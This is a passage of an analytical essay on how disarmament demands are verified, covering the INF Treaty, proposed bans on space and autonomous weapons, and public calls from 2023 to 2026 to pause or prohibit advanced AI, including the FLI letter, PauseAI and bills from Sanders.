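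In April Gorbachev told George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, that he would accept the worldwide elimination of both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles. This went beyond Reagan's original offer and included weapons that the CIA official had thought would make the 1981 proposal look unserious if it mentioned them. Shultz could not agree because he had no instructions to pursue such a ban, and he was still asking for the right to build shorter-range missiles to match the Soviet ones. In his orders to his negotiators three weeks later, Reagan said only that Washington was examining the proposal.

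The allies also hesitated. NATO ministers approved the double ban on 12 June after a heated debate in which Thatcher was the most doubtful leader. She had been delighted by a narrower version in 1981, when she had little reason to expect Moscow to accept it.

The Defense Department responded to the NATO decision by suggesting that the United States convert its Pershing IIs into a shorter-range model and give them to West Germany. In September Weinberger argued for keeping some of the banned missiles with non-nuclear warheads, but Reagan overruled him and took the deal. Weinberger may simply have wanted useful weapons, but his conduct fits Perle's recollection that he had feared the proposal would be accepted.

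He and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or INF Treaty, on 8 December 1987. Under it the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles:

| Country | Intermediate-range | Shorter-range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

The Soviet total included 239 new SS-23s, which Soviet officials said did not have the range to fall under the treaty. Gorbachev gave them up anyway, which angered his military.

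### Washington reduces its own demand for inspection

American officials had settled little about verification when Reagan made his offer. They agreed in November 1981 that satellites and other national means would not be enough, but left specific proposals for later. By March 1987 they were asking for inspections at "any time and place". Moscow had always refused similar American demands in the past.

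To the Americans' surprise, Gorbachev accepted and offered to go further than they had asked. In August Washington presented a new plan with far fewer inspections, which dropped the stationing of inspectors at each side's missile factories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, officials gave several reasons. The State Department's spokeswoman denied that this was a softening, saying that both sides had now agreed to ban the missiles altogether and that a ban was easier to police than a limit of 100 warheads. Other officials said the old plan would have let Soviet inspectors spy on Western facilities unrelated to the treaty. European governments had also raised questions about inspections on their territory.

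The first explanation is sound but incomplete. Under a limit, an inspector who finds a missile has to work out whether it is one of the permitted ones, which means counting missiles as they leave the factory, whereas under a ban a single missile is proof of cheating. Coe and Vaynman's argument that abolition needs closer monitoring than a limit mattered less here, because both sides would still have thousands of long-range warheads, so a few hidden SS-20s would have gained Moscow little.

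But the ban doesn't explain the worry about spying. Soviet inspectors would have been just as curious in March as in August, but by August they were likely to come. A similar reversal took place in the separate talks on long-range weapons, which did not involve a ban. On the day of the signing, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet military chief, offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each side's bombers, and Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

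While Moscow seemed certain to refuse, nobody in Washington had much reason to study what mutual inspection would mean at home. The demand made the Americans look open and the Soviets look secretive, and it placed no burden on American factories or allied bases. Once Gorbachev accepted, Washington had to consult the people responsible for those places, and they objected. The earlier demand may still have been sincere, since officials could want to inspect Soviet sites without ever having pictured Soviet officers walking through their own. But the intrusiveness of an inspection demand is poor evidence of what its proposer would accept, unless the proposer has already worked out how to host the inspectors.

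In this case the excess did little harm, because both governments wanted the treaty and settled on something between the March and August plans. Reagan's message to the Senate, which the Federation of American Scientists published as *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, describes on-site inspections and continuous monitoring of certain facilities, so some factory monitoring had returned. Inspectors made more than 230 visits in the first year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for five more, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspections ended in 2001. The two governments later accused each other of violations, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew.

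### Why the refusal became acceptance

Many people credit Western firmness for the treaty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* says that the United States began to deploy in late 1983 and "the Soviets folded". The deployment did change the bargain. In 1981 Reagan was offering to cancel missiles that might never arrive, but by 1987 he was offering to remove missiles already in place, a few minutes' flight from Soviet targets. The Soviet military supported the treaty because it regarded these as the most threatening weapons it faced, although many officers opposed including shorter-range missiles.

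The timing counts against this explanation. Moscow first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks, and it took more than three years to agree to a separate treaty. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader at the time of the walkout, had died in 1984. Writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), an American who served on the negotiating team credits Gorbachev with restarting the talks. Gorbachev saw the treaty as a step towards halving long-range weapons before Reagan left office, and he made concessions that firmness alone had never produced. In November 1987, the senior CIA analyst Robert Gates was still predicting that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that protected Soviet advantages. Two weeks later Gorbachev signed a treaty under which his country destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

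The simplicity of the demand can't explain the timing either, because it was just as simple during the years when Moscow refused it. The demand probably did help the two sides finish quickly once Gorbachev had decided to accept it. He didn't have to invent a proposal and persuade a suspicious Washington to consider it, because Reagan had been publicly committed to this one for more than five years. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon and other critics complained that the treaty would remove nuclear weapons from Europe and leave the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, but Reagan could hardly reject his own offer on those grounds. A ban also spared the negotiators years of argument over which missiles counted towards a ceiling.

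Gorbachev's change of policy therefore seems the best explanation of why the treaty came when it did, and the deployment helps explain why he thought it worth the concessions. The officials who rejected Nitze's compromise in 1982, which would have let the Soviet Union keep some of its SS-20s, ended up with a better agreement, partly through luck. Weinberger had predicted that Moscow would refuse the zero option, and it did for more than five years.

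## Bans proposed without inspection: space weapons and autonomous weapons

In February 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty, with no inspectors, under which member states would promise never to place weapons in outer space and never to use or threaten force against objects there. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, presented the draft at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 countries in Geneva where a single objection can stop a negotiation. Russia and China revised the draft in June 2014, but formal negotiations on it never began.

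### What the space treaty left out

The 2008 draft defined a space weapon as a device placed in outer space and specially produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space, in the air or on Earth, or to harm people or the environment they depend on. A device counted as placed if it completed at least one orbit, followed part of an orbit before leaving it, or stayed in space permanently.

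Ground-launched missiles that hit satellites never go into orbit, so the treaty would have let a country build as many as it liked. China had used one in January 2007, thirteen months before it proposed the treaty, to destroy one of its own old weather satellites, leaving thousands of fragments in orbit. The treaty also banned force, but the 2014 revision defined force as deliberate damage to objects under the control of other states. That would have covered an attack on another country's satellite, but China could still have repeated its test. Neither version banned research, production or storage on the ground, so a party could have built orbital weapons, kept them ready for launch and given notice of withdrawal when it wanted to use them.

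The definition also depended on what a device was for. In early 2022 a Chinese satellite, Shijian-21, towed a dead navigation satellite into a disposal orbit. A satellite that can do this can probably also tow away one that still works. An inspector who examined such a satellite before launch would learn what it could do but would have to guess what its owner intended.

Russia and China left verification to a possible later protocol. In a 2006 working paper, they had argued that checking satellites would be technically difficult and very expensive, and that a practical approach would be to negotiate the treaty first and wait until conditions were right for verification.

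In formal comments in 2008 and 2014, the United States objected that nobody could effectively verify the ban, that it ignored ground-based missiles, and that it let a party prepare for a sudden breakout. Russia and China replied that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no system for inspecting satellites either. They also said the ban on force would make it illegal to fire ground-based missiles at another country's satellites. That is true, but a party that decided to break its promise would still have had the missiles.

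The United States had objections beyond inspection. Under its 2006 national space policy, it opposed any new legal restriction on its use of space, so in 2008 Russia and China could expect a refusal whatever they proposed on verification. President Obama's 2010 policy was open to arms control proposals that were equitable and effectively verifiable. Russia and China could then have tested whether the United States meant it by proposing an inspection scheme. Their 2014 revision acknowledged the need for verification but still included no measures to provide it.

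This doesn't show that the sponsors wanted a refusal. American acceptance would have suited them well, because it would have ruled out missile interceptors in orbit, an old American ambition that President Trump revived in 2025, while they kept their ground-based missiles. If Washington had then cheated, they could have used those missiles against whatever it had put in orbit. In the terms of the acceptance threshold, their B was large and their L small. Like Gromyko in 1946, they could sincerely hope the other side would accept terms it had good reasons to reject.

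### A promise that anyone could check

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Five months later Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from Earth to their target. Other countries can check this promise without sending inspectors to the United States, because their radars would detect a satellite breaking up and could track the fragments for months or years. They also don't have to agree on what a weapon is, because they only need to establish whether a missile has destroyed a satellite.

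The pledge was narrow, since the United States can still build these missiles, use them in a war, test them against an empty point in space, or attack satellites by other means. It also gave up little, because it already knew its missile worked from shooting down one of its own failing satellites in February 2008, days after Lavrov presented the draft treaty. Russia and China made much the same criticism. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained.

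By late 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge. Most of them had no such missile, so their signatures were weak evidence of their intentions. Of the four countries that had ever destroyed a satellite this way, only the United States had joined. Still, a violation would become public within hours, which makes the pledge a costly signal, though a small one. Breaches of the Russian and Chinese draft, other than an open attack, would have been harder to prove.

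In April 2024, the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials believed that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia and China proposed an amendment to extend the text to all weapons in space. The amendment failed, with seven votes for and seven against, and Russia then vetoed the resolution, which thirteen members supported. The resolution would not have prevented a wider treaty later, so a supporter of a total ban had no need to block it. Russia's conduct is better evidence of a strategic motive than anything in the drafts of 2008 and 2014, although Russia had argued for the same broad ban for sixteen years.

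### A ban with almost nothing to ban

Governments have also proposed bans without inspection in United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a human activates such a weapon, which then selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers.

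In April 2018 China announced that it supported a new protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It made clear that the ban would apply only to use and not to development. Campaigners had wanted a major military power to say something like this for years. But in a position paper that month, China also listed five basic features that such weapons should have:

1. Lethality, meaning a sufficient payload and the means to kill.
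2. Autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task.
3. Impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the device once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate effect, so that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution, so that it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond human expectations.

If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, each feature narrows it. The first two describe roughly what most people mean by a killer robot. The third exempts any weapon with an off switch. The fourth exempts weapons that look for a particular kind of target, which includes almost every weapon an army would want to buy, and the fifth exempts any weapon that runs on fixed software.

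| Weapon | Why it falls outside the definition |
|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself onto a target its pilot has chosen | A human controls part of the task |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles | The crew can switch it off |
| Israeli Harpy drone, which searches an area for radars and dives into them | It attacks only radar transmitters and doesn't learn |
| Landmine | It doesn't learn |
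| Future drone that chooses its own targets and learns from each battle | It escapes if the maker fits an off switch |

Landmines, which soldiers have used for well over a century, come closest to meeting all five conditions in China's proposed ban. China itself bought the Harpy, a loitering munition, in the 1990s. A weapon that met all five would endanger its own side, since nobody could recall it and it might kill anyone nearby. It would also already be illegal, because the laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore have signed its own ban without cancelling any militarily useful weapon. A demand like this sounds maximal, but its definitions leave nothing for it to prohibit.

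Soon after the announcement, Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, pointed out that China's air force had publicised a contest for autonomous drone swarms at about the same time. This was consistent with China's position, since China had never offered to stop development. She saw a degree of strategic ambiguity in that position. The proposal let China side with the many governments that wanted a treaty and made the United States and Russia look like the obstacles, without restricting China's own programmes.

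In 2018 governments had no agreed definition, and on a more charitable reading, China may have wanted to begin with the weapons that everyone would condemn. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which China had held up as a model, is also narrow. It bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. But somebody could have built and sold a useful blinding laser, which was not true of the weapons China proposed to ban.

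China's working paper of July 2022 makes the charitable reading harder to defend. After four years of criticism, China could have shortened the list, but it kept all five features as the definition of "unacceptable" weapons, which it wanted to prohibit. It also added a category of "acceptable" weapons, which could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control, people could suspend them at any time, and their use followed the laws of war. How much control this requires is debatable, since a commander could suspend a thousand drones at once without having chosen any of their targets.

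### What other governments and campaigners wanted

Russia has argued that existing law is enough and that a new treaty would be premature. Like China, it has used a narrow definition, limited to fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance", which seems to leave out exploding drones like the Harpy. China used its definition to propose a ban, but Russia has mostly used its own to argue that there is nothing yet to regulate.

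The United States defines autonomous weapons much more broadly. The Pentagon applies the term to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It allows such weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued for a non-binding text, which governments could apply at once and revise as technology changed. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the United States also held that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

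None of these governments has a consistent position on verification. The United States rejected the space treaty partly because nobody could verify it, but its reported reasons for refusing binding rules on autonomous weapons were that it wanted flexibility and saw no need for them. Russia accepted a space treaty that nobody could verify, but later took the position that existing law was sufficient when other countries proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons.

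In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and that October he repeated the call jointly with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, wants a treaty with roughly the same rules. Both proposed bans are broad enough to cover some weapons.

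Whether this demand was maximal depends on which governments one counts as the other side. It went well beyond anything Washington and Moscow would accept, but most governments already favoured it. Forty-two countries declared in September 2025 that the draft text then under discussion was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign group WILPF reported that the number rose to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, as a group of African states and others joined. Few of these countries build advanced weapons, so most of them give up little by supporting a ban.

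### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for its pilot's permission to fire may differ only in its software from one that doesn't. A country could show an inspector a drone that asks for approval before every strike. After the inspector leaves, a technician could take an afternoon to install a version of the program that skips this step on the whole fleet. Training a frontier AI model takes large buildings full of chips, but a targeting program fits on the drone itself, so inspectors have no large site to watch.

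Reading the drone's code wouldn't solve the problem, because the inspector couldn't be sure that the same code would run in a war. It would also reveal how the drone recognises its targets and therefore how to fool it, which makes this a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

Compliance with a ban on use alone, as China proposed, would have to be checked on the battlefield. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas without banning its possession, and in the Second World War the main armies in Europe kept large stocks but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Each feared retaliation, and a gas attack is easy to recognise. An autonomous attack is harder to recognise because the crater looks the same whether or not a person fired the weapon, and Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how far humans were involved in a particular strike.

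Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, the military would record what the operator saw and decided. It would keep this record secret but give an international body a short code computed from it. If a strike came under suspicion, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the code, which would no longer match if anyone had changed the record. This method wouldn't catch a government that had invented the record before computing the code. It also wouldn't catch one that never filed a code for the strike, unless investigators had other evidence that the strike had happened.

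### Rules without inspectors

Supporters of a treaty reply that most of the law of war works without inspection. Nobody checks in advance that soldiers will spare prisoners, yet governments train their armies to do so and courts sometimes punish those who don't. A rule can affect what a military buys, what its lawyers approve and what its allies will tolerate. Manufacturers may also be reluctant to invest in a weapon that many customers have promised never to use. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors either. Governments adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons in war, and 日本時事新聞 counts 111 parties to it as of May 2026.

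The same argument looks weaker where governments would gain by cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system, and the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, went on to run an enormous secret weapons programme. Blinding lasers had limited military value, so armies could give them up easily. An army that relies on autonomous drones in a war will be less willing to give them up, because they can keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links. Norms can also weaken when governments feel threatened. In 2025 five of Russia's neighbours, including Poland and Finland, moved to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

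How much verification a rule needs therefore depends on what a state would lose if its rival broke it. A few illegal strikes on civilians wouldn't decide a war, so a state can obey the rule against them even if others don't. A state that gave up autonomous drones altogether while its enemy secretly kept them might lose the war. The ICRC's proposal falls in between, because it would forbid autonomous weapons that target people but let states use others against tanks or missiles, within limits. Russia and China could also use the argument about norms to defend their space treaty, but it is weaker there because losing a few important satellites might cripple an army.

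### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference every five years, and campaigners had aimed for the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A group of governmental experts had spent three years drafting what its mandate called "elements of an instrument", and it adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The experts described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without its operator intervening, unless the people planning the attack had chosen the specific target and timing. This description covers far more real weapons than China's five features do. China and the other military powers could agree to it more easily because the report attached no new prohibition to it. The ICRC complained that the experts had failed to agree on what to ban and had mostly restated general principles.

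On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China abstained, eight years after announcing that it wanted a protocol. It passed up a chance to support the kind of negotiation it had asked for, though abstaining isn't the same as refusing, and Beijing may have disliked something else in the text.

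The assembly decides by majority, whereas the CCW needs consensus. Governments arrived in Geneva with proposals that differed in what the experts should write and how quickly. 日本時事新聞 compares them with the decision in the final document, using the version that the UN's disarmament office published as adopted:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
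| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument "without prejudging its nature" | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

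Under the decision, the experts will write the instrument itself instead of its elements. They will work by consensus and recommend its legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The decision doesn't contain the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to accept that word, so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will meet for 20 days over two years, but the seven countries had wanted more days than that in 2027 alone.

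The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not carry out the formal review of the convention, which is the conference's purpose. The final document doesn't name the countries responsible. News reports attribute much of this to Russia. HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* describes how Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and how delegates huddled around its representative late on the last night. The conference ended at nearly 4:45 on Saturday morning.

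The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of the year but said a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, 2026, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

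Guterres did not get what he demanded. But the United States and Russia accepted a deadline for a text that might become binding, which neither had wanted, perhaps partly because of the pressure of 163 votes. The demand's supporters seemed to want an agreement. The seven countries had turned the appeal into a work plan with dates, and when they couldn't get that plan adopted, they accepted a weaker mandate instead of walking out. The United States and Russia gave up little by agreeing, since nothing binds them until they accept a protocol. The experts meet next on 1 March 2027, and any of the 128 parties can still block their recommendation.

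## Public calls to pause or prohibit advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor, and it urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. More than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*. Within two months the letter had over 50,000 signatures.

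The letter gave no method for verifying the pause. In its answers to common questions, the Future of Life Institute said that the call addressed "a very small pool of actors", which would have made checking easier. But the limit was unclear. The letter covered systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the institute wrote of "larger" ones in its answers. OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor the amount of computing used to train it, so a rival laboratory couldn't be sure which of its plans the pause would forbid. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. Outsiders couldn't confirm this, but if it was true, OpenAI may already have been doing much of what the letter called for.

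### What the signatories expected

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or not the right step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it.

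They signed to reach other audiences. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a firm that slows down alone falls behind. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, wanted to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference where a thousand signatures wouldn't. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even without a moratorium.

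This evidence is limited because it comes from a course paper without peer review, and only about a quarter of those emailed contributed. The students also asked their questions after the letter was out and no pause had followed, so some signatories may have remembered being less hopeful than they were. Still, people seldom volunteer that they disagreed with a letter they signed, so the answers admitting disagreement are fairly believable.

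Everyone the students heard from thought AI was moving too fast, and several would have welcomed a pause. Others, such as the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought the letter asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, and may have valued the publicity more than a pause.

### Musk and xAI

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Reiner suspected that companies had slowed down somewhat, but he admitted that nobody could know.

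Musk's conduct drew particular suspicion. He had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it that July. A six-month halt at the level of GPT-4 would have held OpenAI in place while leaving xAI free to hire researchers, buy chips and train models up to that level.

Musk may also have signed the letter sincerely. He had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons as early as 2018, and a person who fears a race may still join it if the others won't stop. In 2025 he said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. But these statements didn't commit him to anything. He could have given stronger evidence of sincerity by binding xAI to stop at a stated level if its rivals did the same, with outsiders allowed to check. Since the rivals never agreed to pause, he didn't have to choose between honoring the letter and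 developing AI at his company. His motives are also weak evidence of why thousands of other people signed.

### Who would end a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute also organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025 and had much wider political support. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Its page later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

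| Call | What would stop | When it would end | Who would decide | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After six months or longer | Not specified | "Verifiable", but no method |
| Statement of 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified | Not specified |
| PauseAI's treaty | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | When safety can be guaranteed | An international agency | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers and other methods |

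Someone has to judge whether the two conditions of 2025 have been met. The UN's climate panel does something like this for climate science, but governments set it up and approve its summaries line by line. A similar panel for AI would give a say to the governments most eager to build superintelligence. Scientists could decide instead, but many of those who know the most about these systems work for the companies that the prohibition would stop. It is also unclear how many dissenters could keep the prohibition in place, because "broad" consensus has no numerical threshold.

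Public buy-in looks easier to measure, since pollsters can ask about it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it released the statement, and 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides that figure into 34% who would allow it once it was shown to be safe and controllable, and 30% who never would. If that 30% never changed their minds, support for lifting the prohibition could not exceed 70%, and a two-thirds majority would require about 95% of everyone else. A simple majority would be much easier to reach. The statement doesn't specify which majority is needed or which public counts, although a worldwide prohibition would presumably involve people outside the United States.

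The same survey shows how loosely people hold such positions. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, while just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both, even though a pause would stop the development they also supported. Fortune (2025) quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure appears to include everyone except the 5% who backed the current fast, unregulated development, regardless of what they wanted instead.

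PauseAI is clearer about who would judge. Its treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve new training runs and model releases. The added detail also makes the demand larger. PauseAI suggests that approval might be needed for models with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, so at that threshold the agency would have to review work that universities and hobbyists can do. PauseAI would also consider banning the publication of algorithms that make training much cheaper, with measures similar to those used against illegal pornography.

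Few coalitions could agree on an agency, limits and penalties. Bannon and Rice could sign the same sentence partly because it left these out. A government that wanted to accept the demand would first have to specify them.

### Demands that Congress could grant

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont chose a more visible target, the data centres full of computers where companies train and run AI models. In December 2025 he became the first national politician to call for a moratorium on new ones. He introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

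A halt to construction is much easier to verify than a halt to training. A site of this size needs permits, a large power connection and months of building work that neighbours can see. The energy secretary could also issue subpoenas and send inspectors, which would help detect upgrades inside an existing building. But companies could keep training in the data centres they already had, so the bill would limit their expansion without stopping them from building more capable models.

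Congress would decide when the moratorium ended, but would first have to pass laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release, share the industry's wealth with the public, prevent data centres from raising electricity bills and give local communities a veto. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, because one Congress can't bind the next. The conditions are best read as a list of what the sponsors want in exchange for ending the moratorium.

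The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Few countries have such laws, so the ban could cut off close American allies. Its obvious purpose is to stop companies from moving their construction abroad and filling the new buildings with American chips. That purpose distinguishes the ban from Nogee's jokers, though it might look like one.

The main obstacle was political. Mother Jones' *Bernie Sanders and AOC are pushing a moratorium on data center construction* (2026) called the bill's passage "highly unlikely", given the Trump administration's support for AI and the industry's spending in Washington. Democratic Senator John Fetterman also opposed it, writing that "A moratorium is China First" (Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth*, 2026). The industry's trade group said a halt would slow critical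 services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs (WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*). Sanders complained that Democratic leaders weren't taking the issue seriously enough (NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*), which suggests that the bill was partly aimed at his own side.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Two weeks later, several House members and members-elect demanded the moratorium at a press conference. They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new* (2026). A bill that once seemed certain to die in committee might now get a vote. President Trump could still veto it, and supporters would need two-thirds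 of each chamber to override him. They could therefore look determined with little risk by passing a sweeping bill that they knew he would stop. The compromise they would accept, perhaps a rule protecting households from higher electricity bills, would be better evidence of what they want.

Sanders's second bill goes further and is harder to check. He and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold as PauseAI's proposal. Companies could not train or fine-tune such systems during the pause, and people who recklessly broke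 certain rules could face up to 20 years in prison. After the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for Democrats to put a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of their agenda "on day 1".

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had its rules in place. This is a clearer test than public buy-in, but it leaves the timing largely to a president who opposes the whole scheme. He could appoint officials quickly and have them write weak rules, or leave posts empty, which would prolong the pause.

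The ban's scope also depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, applies the term to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A company's lawyers and its critics could disagree about whether some models on sale in 2026 already fit that definition.

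The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked "Pause to do what?" and argued that stopping now might make an AI takeover more likely (Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026)). The sponsors would use the pause to build a regulator, though that doesn't show that the regulator would know how to make the systems safe. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that even if the effort went nowhere, it showed Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policy. He could believe that and still want his bill to become law.

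### The dispute among safety advocates

People who fear advanced AI disagree about whether to ask for all they want. In a forum essay of late 2023, Connor Leahy, who then ran the small AI company Conjecture, and Gabe criticised colleagues who privately wanted to stop the race towards AI with human-level general abilities but publicly asked for less. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying. They also considered it bad strategy, because if everyone who wants a halt asks for something milder when a halt seems infeasible, politicians conclude that hardly anyone wants one, and it stays infeasible.

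Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models. They complained that advocates of these policies presented them as a pragmatic middle ground and made a moratorium look extreme. Leahy and Gabe had been told many times that they were a minority even among people worried about AI.

Commenters replied that asking for the second-best policy isn't dishonest. One gave the example of a campaigner who wants a $20 minimum wage but argues for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. In the commenter's view, she is honest as long as she doesn't deny preferring $20. An animal advocate thought no social movement would have got far without compromising and working within the political system. Another commenter worried that people who sincerely disagreed with a halt would be accused of secretly supporting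 one.

The two sides disagree more about how listeners respond to honesty than about honesty itself. A campaigner could tell a legislator that she wants a worldwide halt but would also support mandatory testing. Her candour helps if it makes testing seem more reasonable to him, but if he decides she is a fanatic and stops taking her calls, she can no longer argue to him for either policy.

The honesty argument is also a problem for mass letters. Vardi signed a call for a pause while disagreeing with almost every line of it, so a reader who counted his name as support for the pause would have been misled. By Leahy and Gabe's definition, this comes close to the fault they condemn, except that Vardi's public position was more extreme than his private one.

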